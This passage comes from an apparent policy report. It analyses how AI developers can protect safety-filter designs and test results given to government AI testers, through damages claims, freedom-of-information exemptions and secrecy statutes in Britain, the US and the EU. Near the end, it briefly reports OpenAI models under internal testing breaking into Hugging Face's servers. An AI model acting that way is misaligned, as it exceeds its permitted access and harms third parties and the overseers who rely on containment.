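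English judges can also be sceptical of large claims. In *Force India v 1 Malaysia Racing Team* (2012), a Formula One team claimed millions because a design firm had used its confidential drawings as a shortcut when working on a rival's car. The High Court awarded €25,000, roughly the value of the time the designers had saved.

To recover either sum, the developer must prove that:

- the document was still secret when it leaked. A few people knowing its contents does not destroy confidentiality, as Lord Toulson accepted in *Ingenious Media*;
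- AISI knew, or should have known, that the document was confidential;
- the leak came from AISI and not from the developer's own staff or another tester. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would help, much as typing errors helped BP trace its designs;
- the Crown is responsible for what the official did;
- the competitor used the document, and this cost the developer business.

The first two should be easy to prove. Suppose the developer's lawyers give it a 60% chance of proving the source of the leak, a 50% chance of proving the Crown is responsible and a 70% chance of proving the competitor used the document. If these are independent, its chance of winning is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 21%, and a £7.2 million claim is worth about £1.5 million before legal costs. A contract that made the Cabinet Office responsible for its staff might raise the 50% to 90%, and the value of the claim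 to about £2.7 million. The loser in an English court usually pays most of the winner's costs too, so a developer with a 21% chance might sensibly settle or not sue.

The developer could add the cost of replacing the filter early to any of these figures, but not the harm to other people.

### Suing the European Union

Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause while performing their duties. A company from any country can bring such a claim in the General Court in Luxembourg, usually within five years. It must prove unlawful conduct, actual damage and a causal link between them.

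The conduct must also be a "sufficiently serious breach" of a rule that protects people in the claimant's position. If officials have discretion, the claimant must show that the officials manifestly and gravely disregarded its limits, but an ordinary breach of the law may be enough if they have little or none. The AI Office has no discretion to give a developer's filter document to a competitor, so the test should be easier to meet after a leak than after a considered decision to publish a safety warning.

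Here too, the developer may have difficulty if an official acted alone. In *Sayag v Leduc* (1969), an engineer at Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had an accident while driving visitors to an official appointment in his own car. The European Court of Justice held that driving his own car was not part of his duties except in extraordinary circumstances. Selling a secret seems even further from an official's duties, though the developer could still blame the Commission for poor security.

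The best-known leak case began in 1973, when Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the European Commission documents about the company's trade practices. The Commission later showed Roche copies that let the company identify him as the source. Swiss police arrested Adams at the end of 1974, and his wife killed herself while he was in custody. A Swiss court convicted him in his absence of economic espionage and gave him a suspended one-year sentence. The Commission made him a goodwill payment of £25,000 in 1980, according to Hansard (1984), the British parliamentary record.

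*The price of whistle blowing* (2012) describes Adams's suit as one of the very first damages claims against the European Community. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Court of Justice held that the Commission had broken its duty of confidentiality by handing over the documents without consulting him and by not trying to warn him when it learned that Roche might have him prosecuted. But the court made the Community pay only half of his loss, because Adams had not told the Commission that the documents could identify him and had gone back to Switzerland without asking how the investigation stood. The court left the parties to agree on the amount.

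That reduction seems harsh on Adams, but a developer should expect similar reasoning. If an expert could reconstruct a developer's safety filter from a harmless-looking log, the developer should tell the AI Office so in writing. But the court also held that the Commission could not use the five-year limit against someone who learned the cause of the damage only later, which would help a developer that discovers an old leak.

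Two former heads of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, won damages over press leaks about the EU anti-fraud office's investigation into them. In *Yves Franchet and Daniel Byk v Commission* (2008), the Court of First Instance of the European Communities found that the anti-fraud office and the Commission had acted unlawfully in giving information to the press and to prosecutors, and had damaged the men's honour and reputation. The court awarded them €56,000 and their costs, and the Commission chose not to appeal, according to *The Judgment of the Court of First Instance in the Case Franchet*.

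The judgment also makes it easier to prove where a leak came from. If a leak has several possible sources, and the institution is best placed to show which one it was but offers no evidence, the court can resolve the doubt against the institution. This rule would greatly help a developer without access to the AI Office's logs.

Awards of this size are still typical. In October 2025 the General Court ordered the Commission to pay a Greek scientist €50,000 over a press release that the anti-fraud office had published in May 2020 (Agence Europe, *EU General Court orders European Commission to pay Greek scientist €50,000*, 2025). But these claimants were individuals whose reputations had been harmed, and a company can lose far more.

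### Twelve million euros, then nothing

Systran, a French company, made translation software that the European Commission had used in various versions since the 1970s. In 2003 the Commission invited bids to maintain and improve its version, and another firm won part of the work. Systran objected that the work would expose its know-how and infringe its copyright. The Commission replied that Systran had not proved it owned any such rights.

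Systran sued the Commission in 2007 for about €50 million and won €12,001,000, according to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay Systran liquidated damages* (2010). The court awarded €7 million for the licence fees the Commission would have paid had it asked permission, €5 million for the effect on Systran's sales and development, and €1,000 for non-material damage. An English court would probably make a claimant choose between the licence fees and the compensation for lost business. The General Court also held that when a company gives the Commission technical secrets for one purpose, the Commission needs permission to pass them to someone else for another.

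The Commission appealed, arguing that the dispute was about its contracts with Systran. Some of these sent disputes to arbitration and others to the courts of Luxembourg, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European Commission v Systran SA* (2013). The Court of Justice agreed and set the award aside. The General Court should have sent the parties to the national courts named in the contracts, as Agence Europe's *Court's Systran-Commission ruling quashed* (2013) reports. Systran would have had to start again almost ten years after the Commission had invited bids.

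A developer whose model the AI Office tests under compulsion has no contract with the Commission, so it can sue under Article 340. One that signs an access agreement probably has to sue wherever the agreement specifies, even if the agreement hardly mentions secrecy. It should check which court the agreement names before filing, because a claim in the wrong court can use up the time allowed for a claim in the right one.

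### An order that stopped a publication

EU judges can suspend a Commission decision while they consider whether it is lawful. The Commission fined the glassmaker Pilkington in 2008 for its part in a car-window cartel, and later decided to publish a fuller account of the case. Pilkington objected that the new version would reveal customers' names, quantities and details of how it set prices. In March 2013 the President of the General Court ordered the Commission not to publish that information for the time being, and the Court of Justice upheld the order in September.

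To get such an order, a company must have a serious legal argument and show that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm. Financial loss usually doesn't qualify because a court can award damages later. Pilkington succeeded because an unlimited number of people could have read the information, so nobody could have calculated the loss. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a safety filter's design, because the developer cannot know how many attackers would read it.

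The judges refused to suspend the publication of information about Pilkington's employees, and in 2015 the company lost the main case, partly because EU courts generally presume that commercial information more than five years old is no longer secret. That presumption should seldom affect an AI developer, whose secrets rarely stay valuable for that long. Evonik Degussa, a chemical company, also largely failed to stop the Commission from publishing information the company had supplied about another cartel. In 2017 the Court of Justice set aside part of the judgment against it for formal reasons but essentially confirmed the rest, according to Cartel Damage Claims' *Publication of a detailed non-confidential version of a cartel decision*. A developer can therefore expect more help from the courts in protecting a filter design than in suppressing an embarrassing test result.

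### Suing the United States

A developer cannot sue the US government for damages under either of the two American statutes that seem to fit a leak by CAISI. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the car maker tried to use the Act to stop the government from releasing reports on its workforce, but the Supreme Court held that only prosecutors can enforce it. A company can ask a judge to set aside an agency's decision to release documents on the ground that the release would break the Act, but it cannot get compensation this way.

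The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue each other in federal court for stealing trade secrets, but it creates no claim over "otherwise lawful activity" by a government body. A developer suing the United States for money would lose even if a criminal leak fell outside this exemption, because Congress must clearly consent to such claims and the Act does not include that consent.

In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to many tort claims against the United States. The government is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work if a private employer would be liable under the law of the state where the wrong occurred. State law generally treats misuse of a trade secret as a wrong. The Act excludes the same claims that Congress later excluded from the tort exception for foreign states, including claims over discretionary decisions.

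The drug company Jerome Stevens overcame the discretion exclusion in a suit alleging that the Food and Drug Administration had posted on its website confidential details of how the company made a thyroid medicine. The government argued that deciding what to publish was a matter of policy. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington held that officials have no discretion to reveal trade secrets when the law forbids it, and let the claim go ahead. The Trade Secrets Act can therefore still help a developer by defeating one of the government's best defences. The court did not decide whether the company's allegations were true or how much its loss was worth.

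An American developer could follow the same route if CAISI posted its filter document online by mistake. Google DeepMind might not be able to, because the Tort Claims Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the wrongful decision was made in the United States. A London company that loses business because of a leak in Maryland has arguably suffered its injury in London. Its American parent might have a better claim if it owned the secret.

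### When disclosure is a taking

The American constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) applied this to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell its pesticides, and the law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court accepted that the data were property. Whether the government had taken them depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them:

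- Before October 1972 the law made no promise of secrecy, so disclosure was not a taking. The Trade Secrets Act did not count as such a promise.
- From then until September 1978 the law let Monsanto mark its data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the agency would not disclose them. Breaking that guarantee could be a taking.
- After September 1978 the law said openly how the agency could use and disclose the data. Monsanto had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products.

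Material that a developer gives CAISI without any promise of secrecy resembles Monsanto's earliest data. A written guarantee would help the developer, but Monsanto's guarantee was in a statute, and CAISI has no statute of its own. The government would probably argue that a developer relying on a signed agreement should sue for breach of contract, as Spectrum did. A taking also normally requires an authorised act. The developer might have a claim if CAISI's director published the filter design as a matter of policy, but not if a junior employee sold it.

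The remedy for a taking is money. Monsanto also asked the courts to block the disclosures, but the Supreme Court refused because the company could seek compensation afterwards.

Large takings claims and most large contract claims go to the Court of Federal Claims in Washington. A foreign company can sue there only if its own country lets Americans sue its government. British companies have met this condition since at least *United States v. O'Keefe* (1870), when the Supreme Court held that Britain's old procedure of asking for royal permission to sue was sufficient. The Crown Proceedings Act makes it even easier to show that they qualify. A French developer should also qualify.

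A developer with both a tort claim and a takings claim has to plan which to bring first. For the tort claim, it must give the agency a written demand for a specific sum within two years, and then sue in an ordinary federal court. The Court of Federal Claims allows six years for the takings claim, but it cannot hear the case while another court is considering a claim based on substantially the same facts. The developer may therefore have to finish its tort case first, and if that takes more than about four years, it could lose the right to bring the takings claim.

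## Can freedom-of-information requests expose what testers hold?

The exemptions in British, American and EU freedom-of-information law would probably keep the design of a safety filter secret. The testers' own reports and the agreements behind the tests are easier to obtain. No request appears to have forced a government tester to release a developer's material, but hardly anyone seems to have asked for it.

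In the running example, suppose the journalist asks for four documents: the description of the filter, the developer's internal test results, AISI's report on the model, and the agreement that gave AISI access. The journalist doesn't have to give a reason. A competitor could send the same request, since the requester's identity generally doesn't matter under British or American law.

### A request to the Cabinet Office

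Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, a department normally has 20 working days to reply to a request. Most exemptions are subject to a public-interest test. The department can then withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release, so it must release the information if the two are equal.

| Section | What it protects | Public-interest test |
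|---|---|---|
| 41 | Information from someone outside the department, if that person or another could sue successfully over its release as a breach of confidence | No, but the public interest is a defence to such a suit |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would be likely to harm anyone's commercial interests | Yes |
| 24 | Information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes |
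| 23 | Information that comes from the intelligence agencies or relates to them | No |
| 27 | Information whose release would be likely to harm relations with another state, and confidential information from another state | Yes |

Section 41 best fits the information the developer supplied. The public interest matters under both sections, but section 43 requires the department to justify secrecy, while section 41 requires a good enough reason to break a confidence.

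An agreement is harder to protect than the documents a company supplies under it. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a journalist asked about the terms on which the airline Ryanair used an airport the council owned. The Information Tribunal held that section 41 did not apply because the council and Ryanair had agreed the terms together, so the council had not obtained them from Ryanair. The tribunal accepted that the public might therefore be able to read a whole contract, even one with a strict confidentiality clause, unless another exemption covered it. But it thought that technical information in a contract, for instance in a schedule, might still count as supplied by the company.

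On that reasoning, section 41 should cover the filter document and the developer's internal results but not the agreement. A developer would therefore benefit from keeping technical details out of the agreement, or at least confining them to a schedule that the department can easily remove before disclosure.

AISI's report is harder to classify. Passages that repeat the developer's explanation of the filter are still information from the developer, but a finding that testers got past the filter in an afternoon is AISI's own. The developer could argue that AISI learned this only by using a model it had received in confidence. That argument seems respectable, but no tribunal appears to have ruled on it, and a cautious developer would assume it might fail.

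The department would then fall back on section 43. Releasing a description of how to defeat a filter would plainly harm the company that sells the model, but releasing a score on a test of chemistry knowledge might not, particularly if rival models have similar scores. The developer would probably have to produce its own evidence of harm. In *Derry*, the council suggested ways release might hurt Ryanair, but the tribunal gave them no weight because they had not come from Ryanair.

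Section 24 would probably do more than section 43 to protect the most dangerous findings, such as a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon. A minister can certify that national security requires the exemption, and the journalist can challenge the certificate only on narrow grounds. If GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, contributed to the report, section 23 would protect its contribution absolutely.

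Section 27 gives a developer limited protection. Its exemption for confidential information covers only what other governments and international organisations supply, so it would apply to results that CAISI sent to AISI but not to results that came from an American company. The Cabinet Office could still argue that publishing an American company's results would damage relations with Washington. That argument would be fairly plausible after the White House's attempt in September 2026 to test new models before AISI did.

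### What say the developer has in Britain

The Act does not let the developer veto a disclosure or entitle it to be told about a request. An official code of practice encourages departments to consult companies whose interests are at stake, and a contract can require them to do so.

If the Cabinet Office refuses the request, the journalist can ask it to reconsider and then complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator, which 2025 legislation replaces with an Information Commission. The journalist can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal. The developer has no equivalent right to complain if the department decides to release the documents. It can ask to join an appeal that the journalist has brought, or it can try to stop a release by judicial review if it learns of the decision in time.

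The developer might still have a claim after the department releases a document. Section 41 applies only where the developer could win a suit for breach of confidence. If the department released a document that section 41 covered, the developer can sue, because the Act did not require the release. If the department correctly decided that the public interest justified disclosure, there was no actionable breach and the developer has no claim.

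A Cabinet minister can veto some orders to release information. But in *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015), about letters that the future King Charles had written to ministers, the UK Supreme Court stopped the government from using the veto simply because it disagreed with a tribunal's decision. A developer should not count on a minister to block the release of its documents after AISI has lost an appeal.

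### A request to the Commerce Department

If Google DeepMind gave CAISI the same material and the journalist requested it under the American Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the most important exemption would be Exemption 4. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. Foreign companies can rely on it too.

Exemption 4 became much stronger in 2019. For decades, most courts had treated commercial information as confidential only if its release would impair the government's ability to get such information or cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped the harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case about a newspaper's request for the amount each shop in the country received from food stamps. It held that commercial information is confidential at least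 where its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given some assurance of privacy.

A developer's internal test results should easily meet that standard. The assurance probably need not be an enforceable contract, so even a non-binding memorandum could help if it mentions secrecy.

Congress had meanwhile restored a harm requirement through a separate rule. For requests made since mid-2016, an agency can withhold information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The *Argus Leader* request was too old for this rule to apply. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a science journalist sought passages that the Food and Drug Administration had redacted from records about a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The federal appeals court in New York held that the agency had to foresee harm to the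 drug company's commercial or financial interests. It found that the agency had shown such harm and ruled against the journalist.

The government argues that the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits officials from releasing anything that Exemption 4 covers. If that is right, the foreseeable-harm rule has very little effect on this information. The courts have not settled the question.

CAISI's own report poses the same problem as AISI's, because Exemption 4 also covers only information *obtained* from someone else. Courts, however, let agencies withhold parts of a government document that would reveal what a company supplied. Other exemptions might protect CAISI's drafts, internal advice or classified findings. But there may be no obvious exemption for a finished, unclassified conclusion about what the model can do.

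Congress has closed this gap for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The statute protects what the company supplies, and it also lets the laboratory's director protect the research results for up to five years if they would have been confidential had they come from the company. Most AI models stay in service for far less than five years. For a developer worried about CAISI's reports, this may be the most valuable protection in American information law.

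CAISI's agreements do not appear to be cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as memoranda of understanding, and Axios reported that the updated versions are also memoranda. But an agency can sign a CRADA to carry out a memorandum, so a developer should ask which statute authorizes its agreement.

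Within a week of announcing its newer agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department had removed details of them from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The public can still request the agreements under FOIA.

Companies have more say over disclosure in the United States than in the United Kingdom. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan signed in 1987, generally requires US agencies to notify a company when someone requests its confidential commercial information, and to consider the company's objections. If an agency still plans to release the documents, it must tell the company why before releasing them. The company can then sue to block the release, as Chrysler did.

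Companies can also take over a defence that the government has abandoned. When the Department of Agriculture lost the *Argus Leader* case at trial, it chose not to appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocers, joined the case and took it to the Supreme Court.

### A request to the AI Office

In the EU, a journalist would rely on Regulation 1049/2001, which covers documents the Commission has received as well as those it has written. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations, regardless of any public interest in disclosure.

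The commercial exception requires more evidence than many companies expect. In January 2020 the Court of Justice decided two cases about documents drug companies had given the European Medicines Agency. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a clinical study of its Duchenne muscular dystrophy drug, which another drug company had asked to see. MSD Animal Health wanted to withhold toxicology studies of a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both argued that such reports were confidential as a class and that competitors would use them to get their own products approved.

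Both companies lost. The court held that the agency did not have to presume the reports were confidential. A company that objects must explain how releasing particular passages would specifically and actually harm it, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical. The court accepted that a competitor's misuse of data could justify secrecy in some cases, but said a general claim about misuse was not enough. The agency had already redacted some details of the studies.

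An AI developer could meet this standard for the filter document by explaining what an attacker would learn from each part. Meeting it would be harder for a table of test scores. Bad scores could lose the company customers, but it would be asking the court to protect sales that depend on the public not knowing about a weakness. The public-security exception is a better argument for withholding results that would help someone do harm.

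The developer's position may be stronger if the AI Office obtained the documents in a formal investigation. EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that documents in its merger, cartel and state-aid files are confidential, partly because the laws on those investigations set their own rules on who may see the file. The Commission could argue that the AI Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, supports a similar presumption, though the medicines cases show that the courts don't extend these presumptions to every regulator.

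The Commission must consult a company about its documents unless it is already clear whether they should be released. If the Commission decides to release them, the company can ask the General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime, as Pilkington did. The European procedure therefore protects a developer about as well as the American one, even though the European exemption takes more work to establish.

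### What people have asked for

Several requests about AI policy are on the public record, but as far as is known, none sought a developer's test materials from AISI or CAISI. The requests most closely related to AISI concerned its administration. In September 2024 someone asked about the guests and budget for a safety conference the institute was planning in San Francisco. DSIT's *FOI2024-00412* (2024) records that the department released part of the information within a week. The department took nine days to answer a follow-up question about how to take part, according to DSIT's *FOI2024-00441* (2024).

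A request about the British memorandum with OpenAI also succeeded, though it revealed little. The consultancy Valliance asked what trials had followed from the memorandum, and the department replied that it had not undertaken any, according to the technology news site UKTN's March 2026 article *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU*. The question concerned the use of OpenAI's products in government, so the answer does not show how AISI would treat a request for information about safety tests.

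The agreements themselves have been harder to get. In September 2025 someone asked the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), which has never run AISI, for every current and former agreement with 14 named organisations, including two Anthropic companies. DCMS's *FOI2025/08916* (2025) shows that the department refused on 3 October because finding them would cost too much. Central government can refuse a request that would cost more than £600, or about three and a half days of one person's time. The department did not claim that the agreements were confidential, and it suggested asking about two or three organisations instead. The Cabinet Office would find it much harder to refuse a request for a single testing agreement because of cost.

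Commercial secrecy has justified a refusal in a similar case. DSIT released some information about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment but withheld the rest. On 5 December 2025 the Information Commissioner accepted its reliance on section 43, which protects commercial interests, and section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs (Information Commissioner's Office, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025). The decision offers AI developers some reassurance, but the public has a stronger reason to know that a product is dangerous than to know the details of investment talks.

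The national security exemption has also justified withholding information, but only for part of a document. ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) describes a request to DSIT for information connected with the 2024 general election, which the department refused under section 24. During the Commissioner's investigation, DSIT released one set of information in full and a report with redactions. The Commissioner upheld the redactions (ICO, 2025). A request for an AISI report could well end the same way, with the dangerous passages redacted and the general conclusions released.

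Other departments have lost outright. In September 2025 the Commissioner ordered the Department for Work and Pensions to disclose a list of AI tools that it had said it would publish later (ICO, 2025). HM Revenue and Customs fared worse against Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in tax relief for research, who asked in December 2023 whether its staff used language models on claims for that relief. It first confirmed that it held relevant information but refused to release it. It later said it should have refused to confirm or deny that the information existed (SCL, *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, 2025).

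In *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal disagreed with the Commissioner, who had sided with the tax authority. It ordered the authority to say what information it held and either release it or give proper grounds for refusing. The order came well over a year after the original request and still left room for another refusal. For a developer, the delay is probably more reassuring than the result is alarming, because the model might no longer be on sale by the time a determined requester won.

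Members of Parliament can question ministers, but they have less power to insist on an answer than someone making a freedom-of-information request. In January 2026 one MP asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister, replied on 14 January that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such matters because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can. The MP cannot appeal to a tribunal against such an answer. But anyone could put the same question to the Cabinet Office as a freedom-of-information request, and to refuse, the department would have to name an exemption and defend it. The exemption would be harder to defend for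 any model whose developer had already announced the test.

### The dispute over the American framework

The largest fight over AI testing records concerns the US government's own rules. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' exclusive access to certain new models. Selected "trusted partners" could then use the models before the public did. The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework but did not publish it.

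On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four agencies for the text. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the government relied on (Protect Democracy, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). It sued on 1 September.

The White House science office responded to Protect Democracy's request within two weeks with 132 pages, almost all blacked out, which Marcus (2026) discusses in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and the two sides reached an agreement, but on 30 October the government withheld every record it had found. The Information also reports this refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

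FOIA plaintiffs can usually get a list describing each document that an agency has kept back. The list in this case covers 30 records and 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026):

- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and the exemption for internal advice.
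- A seven-page draft executive order discusses legal authority. The government withheld it as internal advice.
- The other 28 records are messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government cited national security, the 2015 Act and Exemption 4, because it had drawn up the lists of partners from confidential customer lists that had come from outside.

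The emails matter most to developers. Government officials wrote them, yet the government claimed Exemption 4 because the emails would reveal commercial information someone else had supplied. The government could make the same claim for parts of a CAISI report that reveal a developer's design. The claim would be weaker for a finding the testers made on their own.

Some of the government's other grounds look less secure. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites a White House official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. An agency can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it, but a judge may ask why it needed to. The 2015 Act's protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods, so a developer would be unwise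 to rely on the Act alone.

No court appears to have ruled on these exemptions yet. Protect Democracy says it wants the procedures and contract terms, not classified benchmarks, and it isn't asking for model information. If it wins, the public will learn how the government decides which models to test, but not how developers design their filters.

### How much developers have to fear

This record contains very little evidence that a journalist could obtain a developer's filter designs. Officials in both countries have tended to refuse requests at first, and they can cite several exemptions. The American system is also slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the backlog of requests reached a record high in the 2025 financial year, and that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process even a simple request.

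The worry about test reports is better founded. A result can show what a model can do without revealing how the developer built it, so it is hard to call the result a trade secret. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), a US appeals court made a similar distinction about safety studies of artificial lenses for the eye. It held that the studies were not trade secrets because they had too little to do with how the companies made the lenses, though they might still qualify as confidential commercial information.

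AISI's own publications make blanket secrecy harder to defend. AISI has published that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated cyber-attacks from start to finish. If it can say that about one company's model, a tribunal may reasonably ask why it cannot release a similar statement about another's. Where there is a public-interest test, a general preference for secrecy will not be enough. The developer would need a specific reason, for instance that the model is still unreleased or that the weakness can still be exploited.

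AISI could also argue that disclosure might lead companies to stop cooperating voluntarily, which would harm the public interest as well as commercial interests. A tribunal would probably give this argument weight if the developer had said it would stop. The argument is much weaker for the AI Office, which can compel access.

Transparency campaigners have the stronger complaint on the evidence so far. They cannot read the American framework, and a British minister would not confirm which models AISI had tested. Protect Democracy argues that outsiders cannot tell whether government tests look for failures that have already happened. It points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report and outside evaluators had published an analysis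 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and neither required anyone to hand over the model weights.

OpenAI had invited those evaluators, and a company that chooses to publish can decide what to leave out. A developer facing an FOI request has less control and may have only days to explain which paragraphs are dangerous to release. Ryanair's interests counted for little in *Derry* because the evidence had not come from Ryanair, and PTC lost in Luxembourg because it claimed too much was confidential without explaining why in enough detail. A developer can avoid both problems by sending each sensitive document with a short note on which passages must stay secret, for how long, and what harm disclosure would cause. It should also write such a note for the tester's draft report before anyone asks to see the report.

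## Do statutory secrecy duties make up for weak contracts?

In the EU, statutory secrecy duties mostly make up for weak contracts. When the AI Office compels a developer to let it test a model, the two have no contract, but the AI Act imposes a duty of secrecy on everyone who handles the developer's material. Britain has no comparable duty for AISI. Under some British laws, officials can go to prison for revealing companies' secrets, but those laws mainly apply to other public bodies. In the US, an official who leaks a trade secret commits a crime, but only a prosecutor can bring the case, and the developer cannot claim damages under the statute.

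How much a statutory secrecy duty helps a developer depends on whom it binds, what it covers, which disclosures it allows, what penalty follows a breach, and whether the developer can enforce it. The table compares the three testing bodies on these points, along with two British authorities that have stricter secrecy laws: the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition law, and HMRC, the tax authority.

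| Body and law | Whom it binds | What it covers | Disclosures it allows | Penalty for a breach | Can the company enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office: AI Act, Article 78 | The Commission, national authorities and outside experts | Whatever they obtain in their work | Warnings, whistleblowing, sharing with other authorities | None in Article 78; staff face discipline | Yes, in the EU courts |
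| AISI: Official Secrets Act 1989 | Crown servants and government contractors | Security, defence, foreign relations, some information useful to criminals | Those made as part of official duties | Up to two years in prison | No |
| CMA: Enterprise Act 2002, Part 9 | Anyone who discloses the information | What authorities learn under competition and consumer law | Those for a fixed list of purposes | Up to two years in prison | Only through judicial review |
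| HMRC: Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 | Present and former officials | What HMRC holds for its work | Those that serve HMRC's work, and a fixed list of others | Up to two years in prison | Only through judicial review |
| CAISI: Trade Secrets Act | Federal employees | Companies' secrets they learn at work | Those the law authorises | Up to a year in prison and loss of the job | Only by asking a judge to stop a release |

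### What the AI Office can demand

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has already requested do not show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access, including to source code, and appoint outside experts to do the testing. Its request must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

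The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2, the Commission can demand source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state as it runs. It can ask for all the access the developer's own employees have, and more. Even AL3 doesn't require a developer to hand over the weights. Companies refused to give them to British officials in 2023, but a company that refuses the Commission risks a fine.

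A developer could offer to let the Commission's testers work with the weights on the developer's own servers instead of giving them a copy, provided this does not "materially impede" the evaluation. It can also point out that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's purpose, and that Article 78 of the Act lets authorities request only "strictly necessary" data. If the Commission insists on a copy, the developer has about two months to ask the General Court to annul the decision. The deadline for giving access may well be shorter, so the developer would also have to ask the court to suspend the decision.

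The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This is presumably for the same reason that AISI asked companies not to log its tests. The draft would have let the Commission order the developer to "disable and remove" such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, but the final text includes only "disable".

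Without logs, a leak is harder to trace. EU judges may resolve doubt about its source in the developer's favour, as they did for the former heads of Eurostat, but the developer would be better off with evidence. The Commission's decision must set out the conditions of access, so a developer could ask the Commission to promise there that it will keep its own logs or have an independent auditor keep them.

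### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists it among the provisions that started early, although the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* gives a start date a year later, when most of the Act began to apply. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date. The duty of secrecy therefore took effect a year before the Commission could compel access, and it protects documents that developers volunteered during that year.

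The duty binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of whatever they obtain "in carrying out their tasks", and in particular protect trade secrets and source code. This wording may cover what testers find out for themselves, which the main exemptions in British and American freedom-of-information law may not. For example, if the AI Office discovers a way round a safety filter, it has arguably obtained that information in carrying out its tasks. No court appears to have decided the point.

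Article 78 also requires authorities to take adequate cybersecurity measures and to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. A developer would want clauses imposing both duties in a contract with AISI.

The duty of secrecy has several exceptions. One, which the Act takes from the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, protects freedom of expression and people who reveal wrongdoing in the general public interest. It might cover an official who told a newspaper that a company had hidden a dangerous defect, but it would not cover one who sold the filter design. The duty also does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing public warnings.

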